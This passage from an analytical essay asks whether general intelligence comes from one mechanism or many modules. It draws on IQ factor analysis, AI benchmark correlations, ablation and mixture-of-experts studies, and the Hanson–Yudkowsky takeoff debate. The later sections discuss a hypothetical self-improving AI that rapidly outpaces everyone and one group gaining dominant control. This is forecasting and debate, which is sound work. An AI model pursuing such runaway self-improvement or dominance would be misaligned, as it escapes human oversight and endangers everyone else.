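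Krakauer also claims that, once the general factor is removed, progress on one skill comes at the expense of another, because the remaining correlations are mostly negative. I don't think this follows. When five tests contribute about equally to the first component, removing it leaves five remainders that must add up to roughly zero for every model, so if one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. If the remainders have equal variances, the average correlation between them must be −1/4, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. It is more informative to look at which pairs of tests still correlated positively. Competition mathematics did with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic did with coding.

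A test unlike the usual ones is a better challenge to the idea of a single dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A second dimension might also be hard to see in the standard benchmarks because few of them test it.

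### How a thousand processes can look like one ability

Even if every study had found exactly one factor, it would not follow that one mechanism produces it. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary critic of Spearman, gave a counterexample in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent processes, so that how well one works doesn't predict how well any other does. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 500 work.

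Any two tests will have about 250 processes in common. If each process varies by the same amount, the correlation between two test scores is the shared part divided by the size of a test:

r = 250 / 500 = 0.5

By the earlier formula, the first component of ten such tests accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance, which is near the middle of the human range. The other nine components account for 5% each. A researcher would find a strong general factor and no other notable factor, although the mind in the example has a thousand separate parts and no general ability.

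The same model can reproduce the AI results if the tests overlap more. If each test draws on a fraction p of the pool, the average correlation is p. To match Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, each benchmark would need to use nearly three-quarters of the processes. That is a large share, but nearly all benchmarks require an AI model to read a question, follow instructions and give its answer in the right form. On a spatial memory test by Haznitrama and colleagues, weaker AI models often failed at these basic steps, for instance by choosing boxes that did not exist.

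If Thomson's explanation is right, scores on tests that share no processes should not correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that nobody seems able to build such tests. Thomson's model is therefore hard to refute with correlations alone, which is a reason not to treat it as established.

The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Their idea is that abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds knowledge that makes new words easier to learn. Each ability has its own limit, K, set by things such as genes and schooling, and these limits may be independent. But the level that an ability finally reaches, x, also depends on all the others:

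xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (sum of the other abilities)

Here m is the strength of the help. In a version with ten abilities and equally variable limits, any two abilities correlate at 0.5 when m is only 0.075, meaning that each ability gains 0.075 points for every point in another. The first component again accounts for 55% of the variance, this time without any shared processes.

The effect of a single advance depends on which explanation is correct. If a single mechanism caused the correlations, improving it would raise every score. In Thomson's model, improving one process out of 1,000 would raise about half of the scores by a tiny amount, so broad progress would take hundreds of such advances. In the mutualism example, raising one ability's own limit by 10 points would raise that ability by about 11 points and each of the other nine by about 2. The statistic is 55% in all three cases, so a forecaster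 can't use it to judge whether to expect a sudden jump. Experiments that test whether training in one domain improves another are more relevant because they measure the effects of a single change.

### What IQ can and cannot show about architecture

Yudkowsky used the human general factor as evidence in a 2011 debate with Hanson about whether the first group to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry did. Hanson thought the main issue was whether there are powerful undiscovered insights into how to build a mind that thinks well in general. According to his *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think such insights exist, the first being that human mental abilities have a strong common IQ factor. If something makes people better at nearly every mental task, an AI designer who found it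 might be able to improve an AI on all of them at once.

Hanson replied with three other ways to get the correlations:

- People may choose partners who are about as able as they are, but at different things. Their children would then tend to inherit several unrelated strengths together.
- Abilities may complement one another, so that skill at one task makes a person better at others. This is close to mutualism.
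- Some overall resource in brain chemistry may vary between people and affect everything the brain does.

None of these requires people with high IQs to have a feature in their brain's design that others lack, and Hanson saw little reason to believe they do.

Hanson's objection seems right to me. A more basic problem is that factor analysis can only detect things that differ between the people or models tested. Nobody could do arithmetic without a heart, but having a heart doesn't appear as a factor in test scores because everyone tested has one. The core that Byrnes describes would be in every healthy human brain and in no language model, so it would not show up in studies of either group. The presence or absence of an IQ factor is therefore poor evidence about whether such a core exists.

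A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument still has some force. People whose brains share the same basic design still differ greatly in ways that affect many tasks, so changes short of a new design might bring broad gains. But if people differ in the amount of some resource, AI teams might be able to buy more of it. Hanson did not count the advantages of computer hardware as architectural insights, because every competing team can have them. If the general factor came from hardware, there would be no secret behind it for one team to discover.

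### Computing power as the common cause

In AI, compute is the obvious candidate for such a resource. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and developers can increase it by making the model larger or training on more data. A model trained with a hundred times as much compute usually does better at history, coding and mathematics. If a study includes both small and large models, their scores on different tests will correlate even if the tests have nothing else in common.

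Ruan and colleagues give good evidence that compute matters. Within a family of models built in the same way, the main dimension followed a simple rule:

general score ≈ a × log(compute) + b

A straight line of this kind accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family. The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

Kearns went further and called the general factor a proxy for size. Statistically removing the effect of size (the number of weights in the model) cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation on each task. If it were the only thing the tasks had in common, no two of them should have correlated much above 0.52, but the average was 0.64. Kearns's other argument was that the dominant factor splits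 in two when the statistical model includes size. But the change of scale had already produced nearly the same split without size, so size did not make the dominant factor disappear.

Size is also an incomplete measure of compute, because a model trained on 15 trillion words uses 15 times as much compute as an equally large one trained on 1 trillion. So some of the correlation that Kearns found after removing size could still come from compute. Krakauer instead removed the trend with release date, which picks up more of what improves over time. This lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.71. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations, because models from 2019 and 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

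A cleaner comparison would give a broad set of tests to many models that used the same amount of compute but came from different teams with different data and methods. If the correlations fell to about zero, compute would have been the common cause, and the general factor would mostly be a measure of how much compute a model used. If they became negative, there would be a trade-off between abilities at a given amount of compute. If they stayed strongly positive, something besides compute would be raising many abilities together.

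The existing evidence suggests positive but weaker correlations. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates what each family of models contributes apart from the effects of size and data. Families that were better on a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks also tended to be better at mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5. Equal compute is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because the same analysis found that mathematical skill was associated with the amount of data and common sense with the size of the model. A small model trained on a lot of data could therefore beat a large one at mathematics and lose to it at common sense, even if both were trained with the same compute.

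Even a strong factor at equal compute could arise without a single underlying ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. In the contingent world, a well-run laboratory might have better data for mathematics, coding and law, and its models would lead in all three. The scores would look like evidence of a general ability even though the developer had improved each ability separately.

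To tell these worlds apart, a researcher would have to hold compute fixed and change one ingredient of training at a time. A single change that raised scores even on unusual tests nobody had prepared for would be evidence for the deep world. If different changes raised different scores, that would favour the contingent world, in which a broad jump in ability would require many advances at once.

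## What counts as a module in a brain or a neural network

Test scores can't show how many parts a system has inside. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts themselves, by studying people with brain damage and by switching off pieces of trained networks. Their counts differ widely, partly because the word "module" has at least three meanings. It can be:

- a part in a functional description, such as the step in reading that turns letters into words
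- a part that one can physically remove or replace with little effect on the rest
- a component that engineers built separately before joining it to others

The Coder in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research skill, a replaceable agent with its own job, is a module in all three senses.

A system can also have functional parts that are neither removable nor separately built. Suppose a small network forecasts rain and wind, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and passes everything through two neurons (the simple units that make up a network). After training, one neuron carries the sum of the two forecasts and the other carries the difference:

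n₁ = rain + wind

n₂ = rain − wind

The output layer recovers rain as (n₁ + n₂)/2 and wind as (n₁ − n₂)/2. If rain is 8 and wind is 2, the neurons carry 10 and 6, and both forecasts are correct. A functional description of this network has two parts, a rain forecaster and a wind forecaster, but neither neuron handles rain alone. If somebody sets the second neuron to zero, both forecasts become 5. A single training run also produced both forecasters together.

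A more precise cut, which subtracts the rain forecast from both neurons, would leave the wind forecast intact. So whether a part counts as physically separable depends partly on where one can cut.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate about brains in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the nine features that he associated with a module:

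- It deals with a narrow subject, such as colour or faces.
- It runs automatically. People who know English can't hear it as mere noise.
- The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, taking about half a second or less.
- It can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind, which Fodor called informational encapsulation.
- Its outputs are simple. It might identify a dog, but not a proton.
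- It has a fixed place in the brain.
- It breaks down in specific ways. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but are otherwise normal.
- It develops at a typical pace and in a typical order, as language does in children.

A module needs most of these features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so vision does not seem to use everything the viewer knows.

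Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense, but that reasoning and decision-making were not. He argued that almost anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to what they should believe. Botany could bear on astronomy, if somebody found the connection. People also judge a new belief partly by how it affects their beliefs as a whole, for example by whether it makes them simpler. An encapsulated system can't reason in either of these ways, because it can't consult most of what the person knows.

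Fodor modelled this account of belief on the way scientists test theories. If he was right, the abilities an AI scientist most needs are among the least likely to be modular in his sense. But they could still have parts. Reasoning, for example, might consist of many components that have different functions and share information freely.

### Hundreds of modules, or a few

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning, a view called massive modularity. They argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced certain problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a mind made of many specialised systems. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, quotes their estimate of "hundreds or thousands" of these systems.

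*Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a card puzzle that provides some of the evidence. People must say which cards could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Most correctly choose the card showing E, but most also leave out the card showing 4, although a vowel on its other side would break the rule. Many more people answer correctly on some versions of the puzzle. Evolutionary psychologists argue that people do well when the puzzle resembles a social exchange, in which somebody might take a benefit without giving anything in return.

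The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends massive modularity with a weaker definition of a module, which drops encapsulation and several of Fodor's other features. He argues that complex living things evolve step by step, which requires parts that can change independently. He also argues that a mind can't search everything it knows in a reasonable time, so each of its parts must have limited access to the rest.

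Critics have answered each of these arguments:

- A few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices, much as one computer runs many programs.
- Some traits can't change independently. The number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that give the body its left and right sides, and similar constraints seem to link the sizes of different brain areas.
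- A system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it, so limited time doesn't require limited access.
- People who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties, which counts against a separate module for it.

Fodor added that some mechanism must send each problem to the right module, and that this mechanism could not itself be specialised. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that modules could all have access to a shared workspace and each respond only to what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

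The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no compelling general argument for massive modularity and little evidence from brain damage for modules in high-level thought. But supporters and opponents may be counting different things. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that the debate has confused different levels of analysis. Supporters usually mean parts with specialised functions, while opponents mean encapsulated parts. Carruthers likewise complains that many philosophers remain "strangely fixated on Fodor's original analysis". A mind could have hundreds of specialised parts but only a handful of encapsulated ones, in which case both counts would be right.

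### Modules for a subject and modules for everything

*Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, starts from Fodor's distinction between vertical and horizontal modules. A vertical module serves one domain, such as language or mathematics, while a horizontal module, such as memory or attention, supports all behaviour. Suppose a mind handles ten subjects and needs memory, attention and judgement for each. If all ten subjects share the same three faculties, the mind has three horizontal modules. If each subject has its own versions, the mind has ten vertical modules with 30 parts in total.

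This helps explain why lists of the abilities that make up general intelligence are hard to match up. The ten components in *A Definition of AGI* include both kinds: mathematics is a subject, while working memory is a horizontal faculty, used in many subjects. DeepMind's list is mostly horizontal, so it has no separate entry for mathematics.

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots from purely vertical modules, each linking sensors directly to actions, with no central reasoning. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* proposed mostly vertical "agencies" for activities such as playing and eating, but they shared a memory system, and a second "B brain" monitored the first for problems such as endless loops. By the late 1990s, Bryson reports, robots that combined simple vertical modules with a central planner had far outstripped the purely vertical ones. Adding a horizontal part helped in this case,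 though the result covers only the robots of the time.

### The toolbox

The same confusion about what to count came up in an online exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that humans did not evolve separate modules for theoretical physics, chemistry or computer science. Evolution never selected for those skills, which came with other abilities that it did select for. Bensinger therefore doubted that researchers would build an AI as good as people at chemistry long before one as good at mechanical engineering. He expected general reasoning to be complicated and require many insights, but he expected the capabilities to arrive together.

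A commenter agreed that nobody has a chemistry module but replied that no plausible theory of modules predicts one. Modules would handle narrow subtasks, and a real task would use many of them. A toolbox, for example, is general because tools such as saws and screwdrivers together cover most jobs, not because it has a separate tool for building each kind of furniture.

A mind needs as many modules as capabilities only if each module does a whole task. If modules are tools that different tasks can combine, a few can produce a huge number of capabilities. Twenty modules can form 15,504 different sets of five, so a mind with only 20 could in principle have thousands of skills that each use a different set. Samuels makes a similar point about people, who can play chess, balance a chequebook and book flights without a separate faculty for each.

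The toolbox also explains Bensinger's observation. If chemistry and mechanical engineering use mostly the same tools, a system that acquires those tools will become good at both at about the same time. A single general mechanism would have the same effect. The commenter asked whether Bensinger had a strong reason to think the brain works by one universal mechanism instead of many somewhat specialised parts. The absence of a chemistry module is not a strong reason to think so.

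### Switching off a skill

In a trained network, researchers can look for modules by removing parts and measuring which abilities get worse. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this with attention heads, which let a language model use information from earlier in a text. They studied six models with 1 to 14 billion weights. To find the heads that mattered for mathematics, they switched off different random sets of heads, scored the model each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution.

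Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024 heads. Switching off the five most important for mathematics lowered its score on school maths problems by 41 percentage points, but its average on four general tests by only one. Across the six models, the loss in mathematics ranged from about 23 to 60 points, and the average loss on the general tests never exceeded 1.3. The heads found with word problems also mattered for plain arithmetic, so they were not specific to one test. Coding was less concentrated in some models, with losses ranging from 7 to 49 points.

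This is good evidence that some parts of a network matter much more to one skill than to others, but it does not show that the five heads contain mathematical ability. Switching off two of them caused most of the performance loss in Llama 3.1 8B, and earlier research had found that one usually attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These two heads look more like a tool for picking out numbers than a module for mathematics. The model also did badly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others.

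Some attention heads matter for nearly every task. Switching off a single head near the start of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in coding and 38 on the general tests. On maths problems, the model then often kept repeating one sentence. In Bryson's terms, that head would be part of a horizontal module.

The four general tests were all multiple choice, so they could easily miss damage to abilities such as writing a long story. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes a broader check that covers 24 capabilities, including translation, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning. After removing one capability, the experimenter tests the model on about 50 new examples of each of the others.

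The divisions inside a network may also differ from the ones people would draw. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) examines which channels (positions in a network's internal signals) change most in models specialised for mathematics or science in 11 languages. The channels overlapped little between languages, but more between mathematics and science in the same language. These models seem to use largely different channels for mathematics in English and mathematics in Arabic, which most lists would count as one capability.

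### Experts that are not specialists

Designers of mixture-of-experts models divide part of the network into "experts", and a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. This design might make these models seem the obvious place to find modules, and the name "expert" suggests that one handles medicine and another handles law.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested this idea on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A feature is a recognisable pattern in the model's activity, such as one that appears when the text is about anatomy. They then grouped the features by meaning. An expert with a single speciality would have had all 20 features in one group. The average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment,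 so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely come up together and so don't interfere with each other.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found clearer divisions among the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most when the model processed a certain kind of text, such as code or medicine. The sets from two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different kinds. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 6%.

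A model can keep or lose a skill depending on which of its neurons are removed. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in the experts of one model, Qwen3. When they kept the neurons that were most important across eleven domains, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems on a coding test. When they measured importance across only the five domains in which the model has to write out an answer, it solved 63%. As with the rain and wind forecasts, whether researchers find separable skills can depend on whether they divide the model into experts or neurons.

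Researchers still disagree about what the experts specialize in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats some experts as specialists in broad topics if they both receive text on a topic and promote words that belong to it. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we should not expect the router's divisions to match human ones unless developers explicitly train for that.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model to be modular in *EMO*. Normally each token can go to any expert. In EMO, all the tokens in a document must use the same limited pool of experts, because a document usually stays on one subject. Nobody labels the subjects. They trained EMO and a standard model on the same trillion tokens, then kept only the most relevant experts for each subject. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With an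 eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

With all its experts, EMO was nearly as good as the standard model, though slightly worse at school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%). Both are small models with low scores, so modularity might reduce performance more in a leading model. But the comparison shows that the same design can be more or less modular depending on how developers train it. An earlier method, *Gradient Routing* (2024), controls modularity more directly by letting chosen data change only a chosen region of the network.

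### Why a separable skill may still need broad training

Finding a skill in one part of a finished network doesn't show that developers could have trained that part alone. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives an example from an artificial task. Each problem contains 64 random ones and zeros. In each of four simple subtasks, the network must determine whether a different set of four positions contains an odd or even number of ones. In a composite subtask, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

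The composite subtask is hard to learn gradually because even someone who knows 15 of the 16 digits has only a 50% chance of being right. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five subtasks, and 27 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite subtask alone learned it within 2 billion. The successful networks probably learned the four small answers first and then learned to combine them.

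In similar networks, they tried to keep one composite skill and delete another. Removing neurons often failed to separate the two skills, and the degree of entanglement varied between training runs. But extra training on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero, preserved it and permanently removed the other. So it may be possible to isolate a narrow skill in a broadly trained network even when training a network from scratch on that skill alone would fail.

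The task is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, and plenty of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, do learn from narrow data. The results from Michaud's team were also less clear in a real language model. When they shrank Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least relevant, once they had retrained what was left. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou's result for coding, because Zhou's team did not retrain the model after removing neurons. Retraining can rebuild a skill from whatever remains, so performance afterwards is weaker evidence of where the skill was before. Michaud's team leaves open whether such models contain many task-specific circuits or one unified algorithm.

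The parts of a network can also change roles while it learns. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at the first and last saved stages of initial training in two models. The correlation between the early and late rankings was only 0.34 in one model and 0.45 in the other. A map of the finished network is therefore a poor guide to which parts mattered earlier in training, or to how each part depended on the others.

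Capabilities that share neurons may still be able to develop separately. The rain and wind forecasters share both of their neurons, yet anyone could have trained one network for rain and another for wind. To find out whether parts can develop separately, researchers have to train them separately and then join them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with experts trained on different collections of data. When each expert continued training only on its own data, the experts became too different to merge easily. The researchers instead trained each one alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, to keep the experts compatible with it and with one another. The experts all began as copies of part of that model and use its attention layers, so the method adds parts to an existing general model rather than building one from independently developed parts.

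## The case for and against one general mechanism

A network can learn all its skills in the same way even if those skills are partly separable. So people who argue about a special mechanism may mean one in the finished mind or one in the process that produces it. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out two hypotheses that help to separate these two meanings.

### Compact and ensemble intelligence

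The essay calls intelligence compact if there are general-purpose optimisers (procedures that search for good solutions) that are not themselves collections of narrower ones. According to the compact intelligence hypothesis, one such procedure works efficiently across most real problems, though not necessarily every conceivable one.

The word "efficiently" matters because a procedure can work on every problem and still be too slow to be useful. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, checking names at random takes about half a million checks on average, while halving the list at each step takes about 20. Random checking, unlike halving, also works on unsorted lists, but it is always slow. If intelligence is compact, some single procedure is both fast and widely applicable.

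Ensemble intelligence is the hypothesis that general ability comes from selecting and combining many narrow procedures. The system may use several procedures on one problem and reuse a procedure across many problems. It could also create a new procedure for a new kind of problem, so it need not store them all in advance. Researchers would then improve the system mainly by finding better ways to choose, create and coordinate its procedures.

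A mechanism with a short definition is not necessarily compact in the essay's sense. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, can be defined in a few lines. The essay does not count it as compact, presumably because it works by combining a vast number of specialised programs.

The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mostly because of how human brains develop. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general face recogniser would not narrow in this way. However, a general learner that adapted to the faces around it would also narrow. The essay itself mentions that in people born blind, the visual part of the brain takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that the brain learns flexibly.

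A commenter on the essay distinguished three kinds of mind:

- one that applies the same process to every task, without adapting
- one that builds special-purpose processes as it needs them
- one that has a fixed set of special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them

The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about minds that build their own processes. Such a mind has many narrow tools, but its ability to make tools is general. Much of the apparent conflict between the two hypotheses disappears once it is clear whether "general" describes the tools or the ability to make them.

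### From transfer to takeoff

The hypotheses differ on transfer, meaning how far improvement in one domain carries over to others. If intelligence is compact, an AI that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting elections. If it is an ensemble, the AI may have to learn about elections separately.

According to the essay, takeoff would be considerably faster if intelligence is compact. Each improvement would help in every domain, so research would be more profitable and attract more money. Without transfer between domains, superhuman AI might not even be worth its cost.

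The inference from lack of transfer to slow progress assumes that computing is scarce. Suppose an AI needs ten rounds of improvement to become superhuman in a domain, each round takes a week, and there are 100 domains. If every gain transfers fully, the AI needs ten weeks. If nothing transfers, it needs 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. But a commenter asked why an AI couldn't learn all the domains in parallel. With 100 copies, one for each domain, the job takes ten weeks again, although it uses 100 times as much computing as it would with full transfer, and somebody still has to join the results.

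A new learning method that cut the ten rounds to five would also halve the time in every domain, even if no knowledge passed between them. The essay accepted that such improvements are possible, but pointed out that they help a system learn new domains faster without making it more accurate in the ones it already knows. This distinction matters less if the system can easily relearn old domains.

The economic part of the argument is weaker. It relies on a model in which an AI earns money from accurate predictions, as an insurer does, and each further gain in accuracy earns much less than the one before. By the essay's own account, the model fails where the winner takes most of the prize. A commenter added that profits from betting depend on being better than other bettors, so returns could rise steeply as an AI approached human ability and fall off only after the AI had surpassed it.

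Compact intelligence need not arrive suddenly either. Researchers might find the general procedure early and still need hundreds of small discoveries to make it work well.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on undiscovered insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about those discoveries. They debated on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to published ones, and builds an AI that can improve itself until it is far ahead of everyone else. In 2008 he thought this rise might take a week but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson considered this possible and worth somebody's attention, but unlikely, because an AI that began with almost no knowledge would have to out-learn the rest of the world combined.

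In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on representing cause and effect, and said the number was definitely not one or a thousand. Soon after, he said that one or two might be enough to let a machine outcompete everyone. The two estimates are compatible if other researchers publish most of the ten and one team keeps the last one or two to itself.

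He argued for a small number partly from the size of the genome. By his figure, humans have some 30,000 genes for the whole body, so the inherited design of the brain can't be enormously complicated. This limits how much design a baby starts with, but not how much an adult brain has learned, which was what Hanson cared about.

*Debating Yudkowsky* lists Yudkowsky's six reasons for expecting powerful undiscovered insights, along with Hanson's replies.

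| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Human mental abilities share a strong IQ factor | Other causes could produce the same correlations |
| People make many specific mistakes in reasoning | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the mistakes may do little harm in typical choices |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate culture, and chimpanzees could not copy them |
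| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many humans can't either, with no sign that their brains lack a special feature |
| The invention of science led to progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and no change to the brain |
| Researchers who aim at general intelligence focus on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

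The argument from mistakes shows that a mind could exceed human ability. Yudkowsky thought that a mind that didn't follow false trails or cling stubbornly to ideas could do the thinking behind science at least a thousand times faster than we do. But Hanson answered that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. Fixing the flaws in human thinking might take anywhere from ten insights to ten thousand.

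Yudkowsky's own earlier work weakens the argument from IQ. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains why complicated biological machinery is nearly the same in every member of a species. If an eye needed five independent genes, and each occurred in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would inherit a complete eye. Evolution can therefore build such machinery only from parts that almost everyone already has. So clever people are unlikely to have a complex mechanism that others lack, and the paper advises AI researchers not to concentrate on differences between people.

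That paper also rejects a single mechanism. It describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of many subsystems that depend on one another, much as the body depends on the heart. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for one essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy" because physicists sometimes explain many phenomena with one equation. His design had five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

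So Yudkowsky could believe that intelligence has many parts and still expect a fast takeoff. He argued that evolution could add each part only once it was useful for some other reason, whereas human designers can plan several parts together. They might first build a complete but weak mind, which could then help to improve itself. In terms of the three counts, he expected many modules but few remaining discoveries.

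### Hanson's case for content

Hanson thought that people overrate a mind's architecture, or overall design, and underrate its content, meaning its knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared minds to cities. New York has plenty of design faults, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's value comes from what is already there. Cities improve through many small changes, and Hanson expected minds to improve the same way.

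Hanson also gave the example of a team that tried something like Yudkowsky's plan. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the people building them.

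Hanson gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare:

- Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and those with a wide scope are rarer.
- The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth without giving an immediate jump in population. Hanson inferred that what had improved was the spread of innovations.
- Veteran AI researchers say that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
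- Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired, concluded that the main obstacle was content.
- Most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, or when a team combines many small contributions.

The record of other innovations is a sensible starting point, but it can't settle whether AI is an exception. Years later, Hanson said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that some kind of AI work had produced unusually large and general advances. The claim about rearranging old ideas is harder to test. The transformer rearranged older components but had a far larger effect than most rearrangements.

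The lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, led to a clear failure. He decided that Eurisko learned slowly because it knew too little. In his next project, Cyc, people typed in common-sense facts by hand so that the program could eventually read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He said that one can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without its learning that Paris is the capital of France.

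Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which grew to some 25 million statements that today's leading systems don't need. Its failure doesn't show that content is unimportant, because hand-typed statements may just be a poor form of it. Language models acquired far more content by training on text, which required a suitable learning method.

### Why chimpanzees do not do science

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the most influential argument that a small change can be decisive. Yudkowsky estimated that their ancestors separated only about five million years ago, and in 2011 he put their shared DNA at 95%. They have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not had time to add much complex machinery. Yet only humans build rockets. If a small change to a brain could have such a large effect, a small change to an AI might too.

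Hanson attributed humans' gains to culture. Language let humans pass on knowledge precisely, and their free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, and then it builds on itself. Chimpanzees could not copy what humans had gained, while later farmers and factory owners could copy one another. Hanson granted that something in the brain may have made culture possible. But he asked how many more changes of that kind remain, because a machine in a basement would need an advantage over people who already have culture.

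Yudkowsky replied that upbringing does not close the gap. Kanzi, an ape raised among humans, learned an impressive amount by watching but did not learn to do science. Hanson answered that people have domesticated very few animals, and that tamer chimpanzees could do many jobs. The lack of domestication better explains why chimpanzees don't work in warehouses than why none of them does physics. On physics, Yudkowsky seems right that their brains lack something ours have.

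In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reply in an essay called "Takeoff Speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano accepted that simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at science or technology. He argued that evolution had not made those changes because a chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so it was not selecting for those abilities. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements early. On this view, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would come after years of selection for usefulness and would already do a good deal of valuable work.

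Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He focused on the ability to accumulate culture and considered three explanations for why other animals have so little of it:

- Culture may not be useful until an animal has other advanced skills (40% likely to be the main explanation).
- Evolution may have neglected culture even though it would have been useful (45%).
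- The skills that culture needs may be too complex to evolve quickly (15%).

Only evolutionary neglect fits Christiano's argument well. One reason for neglect is that a good speaker gains nothing from language if nobody else understands it. But Ngo noted that animals have evolved other cooperative behaviour, which often began among relatives.

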